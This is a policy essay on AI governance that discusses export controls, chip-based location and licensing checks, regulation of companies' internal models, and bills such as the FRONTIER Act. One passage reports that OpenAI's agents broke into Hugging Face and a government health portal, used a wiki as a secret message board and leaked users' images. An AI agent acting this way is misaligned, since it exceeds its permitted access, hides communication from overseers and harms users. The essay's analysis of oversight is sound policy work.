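On 16 October the commerce ministry published a draft that would put 23 AI technologies under export control. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but could still serve foreigners through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including through open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

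This exemption is narrower than the one in the American rule of January 2025. It plainly protects Kimi K3, which is already public, but the developer of an unpublished flagship model might need a licence before releasing it, even if the procedure is simple. Beijing would then have a formal way to stop a release before the weights are public, which is the only time stopping it works. Much depends on the final text and on how officials apply it.

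### Controls built into chips

Some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce rules, which might work even after a model's weights have spread. A location check is the simplest version. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

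maximum distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia, but it can't be in Beijing, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away but can't make it look nearer without extracting its secret key.

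Licences built into chips would go further. A secure part of the chip would hold a permit that expires after some months or a certain amount of computation, and the chip would slow down or stop unless someone renewed the permit. The owner could renew it offline with a code delivered by hand, so the system could work in a military base without internet access. Gomes supports a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, which would also let chips prove, for example, that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing anything else about it. He proposes starting with signed records of large training runs and regular check-ins.

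Little of this is in use. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that would let data-centre operators check where their chips are. Many computers can already run programs in a protected area, but mostly on central processors rather than the graphics chips that AI depends on. In tests that Gomes cites, graphics chips ran DeepSeek models 12 times as fast as central processors on average. The full FlexHEG design would need new chips.

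Nvidia rejected built-in kill switches in 2025, arguing that hackers would exploit them. Foreign buyers have another reason to object, since a hospital in Canada could reasonably worry after the June directive that Washington would one day refuse to renew its permits.

Chip-based controls suit data centres because their operators buy new chips in bulk, keep them connected and have contracts with the manufacturer. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in Epoch AI data that Gomes cites, and China about 15%, so their two governments could cover most of it. Laptops and gaming cards are scattered among millions of owners and stay in use for years. The RTX 5090s that people own today were not built to require a permit, so these controls would not affect them.

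A chip can also count its operations but can't easily detect their purpose, because summarising records and writing attack code use the same kinds of multiplication. A manufacturer could make chips run only approved models, but somebody would have to approve every hospital's fine-tuned version, and people would still have older, unrestricted chips.

### The displacement argument

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's capital district, argues that restrictions on open weights may reduce what authorities can see more than they reduce the danger. He expects people without a supervised alternative to get models through informal channels, rely more on foreign clouds or move to providers outside Western rules. Countries without the chips to train their own models would lose the most.

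His evidence shows that people evade controls, but not how many would evade restrictions on weights. Besides the smuggling case, he cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited public AI tools. Most such tools are hosted, so the survey is about workers disobeying employers, not local models. Uren describes a better example of users being offered a way around a restriction. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June directive, though that directive restricted closed models.

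Whether a ban makes use of an open-weight model less visible depends on how many people were already running it privately. Suppose 100,000 people use the model and a ban leaves 1,000, all on private machines. If 99,500 of the original users went through cloud companies that kept records, the number of unsupervised users has doubled from 500 to 1,000. If half of the original users ran the model privately, the number has fallen from 50,000 to 1,000.

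The best reply to Gomes is that if a regulator stops a dangerous model before publication, and nobody else has published an equal one, the people who wanted it have no alternative to move to. His argument is therefore strong against restrictions on models that have already spread, but much weaker against testing before release. Blocking a release would still only delay access until another developer publishes something similar, which could be a matter of months at the present pace.

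Gomes doesn't oppose all control. He expects that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people where auditors can see them, although those who specifically want to avoid oversight, the people a security agency most wants to find, would still leave.

### If the strongest models need data centres

If the best models became too large to run on any machine a person could own, police would have less reason to care what was on people's laptops. Download sites would also matter less, and cloud companies much more. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, and large data centres would be an obvious one.

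Controls on training compute would still be useful, but regulators would need different thresholds to catch the use of finished models. On the earlier assumptions, 41 large servers with a total of 328 chips could match OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem. It would take about 300 times as many chips to trigger the reporting that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. A single agent attacking a company's network might need only one server.

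Restricting publication would become less urgent as a way to keep a model from individuals, but it would still matter for keeping it from states and criminal groups that can rent or buy servers. Developers could also distil a very large published model into smaller ones. If models that run on gaming cards stay about two years behind the frontier, as Osman's forecast implies, a dangerous ability that first appears in data centres would reach private machines about two years later.

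These controls would also make users of open-weight models less independent. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own $740,000 server needs nobody's permission today. If governments licensed the chips, the hospital would still own the server and hold the weights, but it would have to keep renewing its permission to use them.

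## Rules for companies that hold the strongest systems

Controls on customers and published weights do not affect a model that never leaves the company. Anthropic's Model 2 had no customers or published weights, but staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. If automated research makes such models the most important ones, governments will need rules for what companies do before they release a model, or if they never release it.

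### Why rules tied to release miss internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that companies have to disclose very little about their internal use of AI, because most legal obligations begin when they release a model to outsiders. Yet a company's own staff may use a differently configured version, give it more access to the company's systems and rely on it for more consequential work. Companies often fix a released model after customers complain that it misbehaves, but an internal model has no outside users to complain about it.

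Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had raised the problem a year earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Apollo saw internal deployment as a possible legal loophole. It thought that some existing rules could in theory cover internal use, but that such use is hard to govern because outsiders don't know what companies do with their own models.

A definition can create such a loophole. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress, would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so Model 2 would need no such report, although other parts of the bill do cover internal use.

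The proposed remedies affect different dangers, roughly as follows:

| Remedy | Misuse by outsiders | Loss of control | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal models and research | Little effect | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Assessors inside the company | Reduces it a little | Reduces it | Reduces it a little |
| Government review before release | Reduces it | Little effect | Little effect |
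| Power to block a model | Reduces it | Reduces it | Gives officials more power |
| Fair treatment of customers | May increase it | Little effect | Reduces it |
| Public computing power | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces it |
| Publishing older weights | May increase it | May increase it | Reduces it |
| A halt to frontier development | Reduces it | Reduces it | Preserves the leader's lead |

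### Reports on internal models

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already has a similar requirement. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours.

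Such reports might cover incidents like those at OpenAI. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the company has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face and a non-public Australian government health portal, used a German wiki as a secret message board, and leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. Under a 72-hour rule, officials would not have to wait for a company to admit such incidents.

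Companies would not have to say in their quarterly summaries how much research AI is doing. A company could double its pace and report only that it considers the risks acceptable. A more useful report would include the kinds of data METR studied at Anthropic, such as unreleased models' scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. The nearest example is a risk report that Anthropic published voluntarily in February 2026, which has a section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR's copy contained five passages missing from the public one.

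Reports are weak mainly because the company writes them. The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation would not deter a company that spends about $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

The bill also has a gap where coverage matters most. A developer counts as large only if, over three years, it has both revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. A company that raised $20 billion, sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would not have to file the summaries. Anthropic's own June policy framework would cover such a company, because it applies to developers that pass either a revenue test or a spending test, as Quartz (2026) reports. The framework also lists AI-accelerated AI development as a separate catastrophic risk.

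### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests can show a model's capabilities, but not how the company uses it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

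In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

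Unlike bank examiners, however, whom a bank can't send home, these assessors are inside because the companies invited them. METR protects its independence partly by refusing payment for any of its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The right to publish is much less useful when the company can remove the evidence, as Anthropic did with most of what METR found informative about Anthropic's research speed.

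The FRONTIER Act would require inspections of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", whose work must cover internal use. The organization would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company could redact trade secrets from the public version but would have to justify each redaction. Officials could read the full text and review redactions they thought too broad.

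The company would still choose its inspector, which gives inspectors a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill lets the government revoke an inspector's licence if models the inspector verified turn out to be inadequately protected. Enforcing this requires a competent licensing office, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set one up.

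### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their new frontier models up to 30 days before release, but expressly rules out a mandatory licence. An earlier version allowed 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says "trusted partners" can also get early access, so that they and the government can fix software flaws before attackers have the model.

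Reviewing models before release could reduce misuse if developers take part, but it comes too late for most of the dangers of internal use. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so a 30-day review before the announcement would have started nearly two weeks after internal use began. A model the company never planned to release would not be reviewed.

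On 10 June, Amodei argued that the order should go further by making tests mandatory and creating a legal power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Two days later, the government restricted his company's models under export law.

### Who may block a model, and on what proof

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would put the Commerce Department in charge, as would the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both bills set a similar standard of danger, an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. They differ mainly in who has to be convinced before a model is stopped.

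| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| Proof needed first | The Secretary's own preliminary determination | A case that persuades the court |
| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
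| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the government | Certify themselves |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop a model's development, release or internal use before any hearing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the developer can then demand a quick hearing and appeal to a court. At the hearing, the Secretary must justify the order. A longer suspension needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding.

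Under Anthropic's draft bill, a model keeps running until a judge agrees to suspend it. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that a single court in Washington would hear these cases. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would not have to defer to the Commerce Department and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

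The evaluators would also be weaker. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. However, an evaluator chosen because its audits are undemanding may not find one.

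Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that courts already act quickly on urgent chemical and workplace dangers. He conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him in full and answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first. Mowshowitz adds that the government already stopped Fable 5, but without a proper procedure.

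The June episode partly supports Cimino's worry, because Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off for all its users for more than two weeks over a weakness that the company said added almost nothing to what other models could do. But the FRONTIER Act would have made the order to do so harder to defend, because the Secretary would have had to state his reasons and the bill does not count publicly available help with weapons. Stopping first is also easier to justify for an internal model than for one on sale, because no hospital or software firm loses a service it depends on.

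Neither bill would clearly stop the government from acting as it did in June. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would leave export controls in place. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to use its procedure to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could avoid that procedure by giving another reason.

Anthropic's draft is stronger in some respects. Hashim credits it with better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated research. Its lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations also matters, because the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise that Act's 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year, and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. The leaders' newest models would still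 exceed the threshold, but a follower's equally dangerous copy might not. Starting at 10^25 postpones this problem by about 15 months. However, Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe.

Both bills would replace state laws such as SB 53 on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping limits on state law made it harmful on balance. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state law in its own draft.

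Other members of Congress want the government to have more direct powers. After the Hugging Face break-in, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), and Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

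### Fair treatment of customers

A fair-access law would make providers offer similar customers similar terms, explain refusals and give notice before they withdraw a model. The nearest example is American telephone law, which bars companies from discriminating unreasonably between customers and generally requires them to get the regulator's permission before they discontinue a service. With 90 days' notice, the software firm could move its product to another model. A duty to disclose restrictions would also have stopped Anthropic from secretly weakening Fable 5's answers about AI research.

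But the law can't require a provider to give 90 days' notice to a customer it suspects of planning a cyberattack. It would need an exception for misuse, and the provider would be the first to decide when the exception applied. A regulator could review those decisions afterwards, but only by looking at customers' records, and the dissident might object to that.

Fair-access duties also cover only what a company sells. If they are too strict, they give the company another reason to keep its best model for internal use. And they don't bind governments, so they would not have prevented the June shutdown.

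### Public computing power

Governments could buy chips and let universities, small companies and auditors use them. Switzerland's national model is a small example. On the earlier assumptions, the servers needed to match OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would cost about $30 million, which many countries could afford. Governments could rent out the servers when no researcher needed them.

A public programme of CERN's size could run strong models and check companies' claims about them, but it could not keep up with the leading developers in training new ones. CERN, the physics laboratory that more than twenty countries fund together, has an annual budget of well under $2 billion, and Anthropic spends more than that on compute and infrastructure in three weeks.

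Whoever owns the computers decides who may use them. If several countries owned them jointly, it would be harder for one government to cut the others off, but the countries would need to agree in advance on how to share computing time. They would also need a model worth running, and the strongest might not be available to them.

### Publishing older weights

A government could require companies to publish each model's weights some time after their staff start using it. Patents are similar in that inventors disclose how an invention works in exchange for temporary exclusive rights. Some companies have voluntarily published the weights of older models. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI did so for a Grok model that had been its best the year before.

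A rule with a one-year delay would require Anthropic to publish Mythos Preview's weights in February 2027. That would change little, because anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the later Mythos 5 on AISI's newest simulated networks. The rule would matter only if open-weight models fell more than a year behind the leaders' internal systems. It would then keep the lag at about a year, which would help the clinic and the independent researcher much more than a state facing an opponent with the newest model.

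In that situation, though, the published model would also be far more dangerous than anything criminals could otherwise get, and nobody could recall it. A regulator could exempt models that fail safety tests, but if the strongest models kept failing, the exemption would cover most of the models the rule was meant to release. Companies would also object that publication reveals how they designed their models. The rule also can't work unless companies report their internal models, because a government can't demand the weights of a model it doesn't know exists.

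### Halting frontier development

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt frontier AI development. Sanders also arranged a closed-door session for his colleagues, with speakers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI partly agree with him. LawAI reports that all three called for slower development within a few days of each other, though each has an obvious reason to want the others to slow down.

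The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried something similar in November 1958, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Seismographs could detect many of the explosions, which gave each side some assurance that the other had stopped. Large training runs are also hard to hide, but a company's AI agents can look for better training methods on the same servers that answer customers' questions.

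A halt to training alone might therefore only delay progress. If agents kept finding improvements for a year, the company could apply them all at once when the halt ended, much as gw suspects OpenAI did with two years of human research. To prevent this, a halt would also have to cover some internal uses of existing models, and inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary software work.

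A halt would also preserve the leader's advantage as long as everyone obeyed it. The company with the strongest model could keep using it, and no competitor could legally build a better one. Howard's proposal avoids this by restricting only the leader, but then competitors keep advancing the frontier, which is what supporters of a halt want to prevent.

### Secrecy and oversight

The measures that protect a model's weights from theft also hide how the company uses the model. A company that gives only twenty people access to its best model has fewer potential spies, but also fewer people who might report an executive for misusing it.

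The conflict between inspection and secrecy is manageable because inspectors can examine a model without taking a copy away. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies may require auditors to work on the premises and may restrict what they copy or write down. The Act exempts the inspectors' assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests and limits access to the companies' own risk and incident reports to officials who need them. These rules protect secrets from competitors and foreign states, but they require the public to trust a small group of inspectors and officials.

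That is a poor arrangement if the officials are the danger. The bill defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and excludes lawful activity by the federal government from the definition. A company could use its internal models to take over a market, or a president could use those models against political opponents, without meeting the definition. Inspectors would also have no explicit duty to look for the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear.

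The bill offers one useful protection by letting state attorneys general receive the risk reports and the inspectors' findings. An administration would find it harder to ignore or conceal a dangerous internal model if an attorney general from the other party had also read about it, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely.
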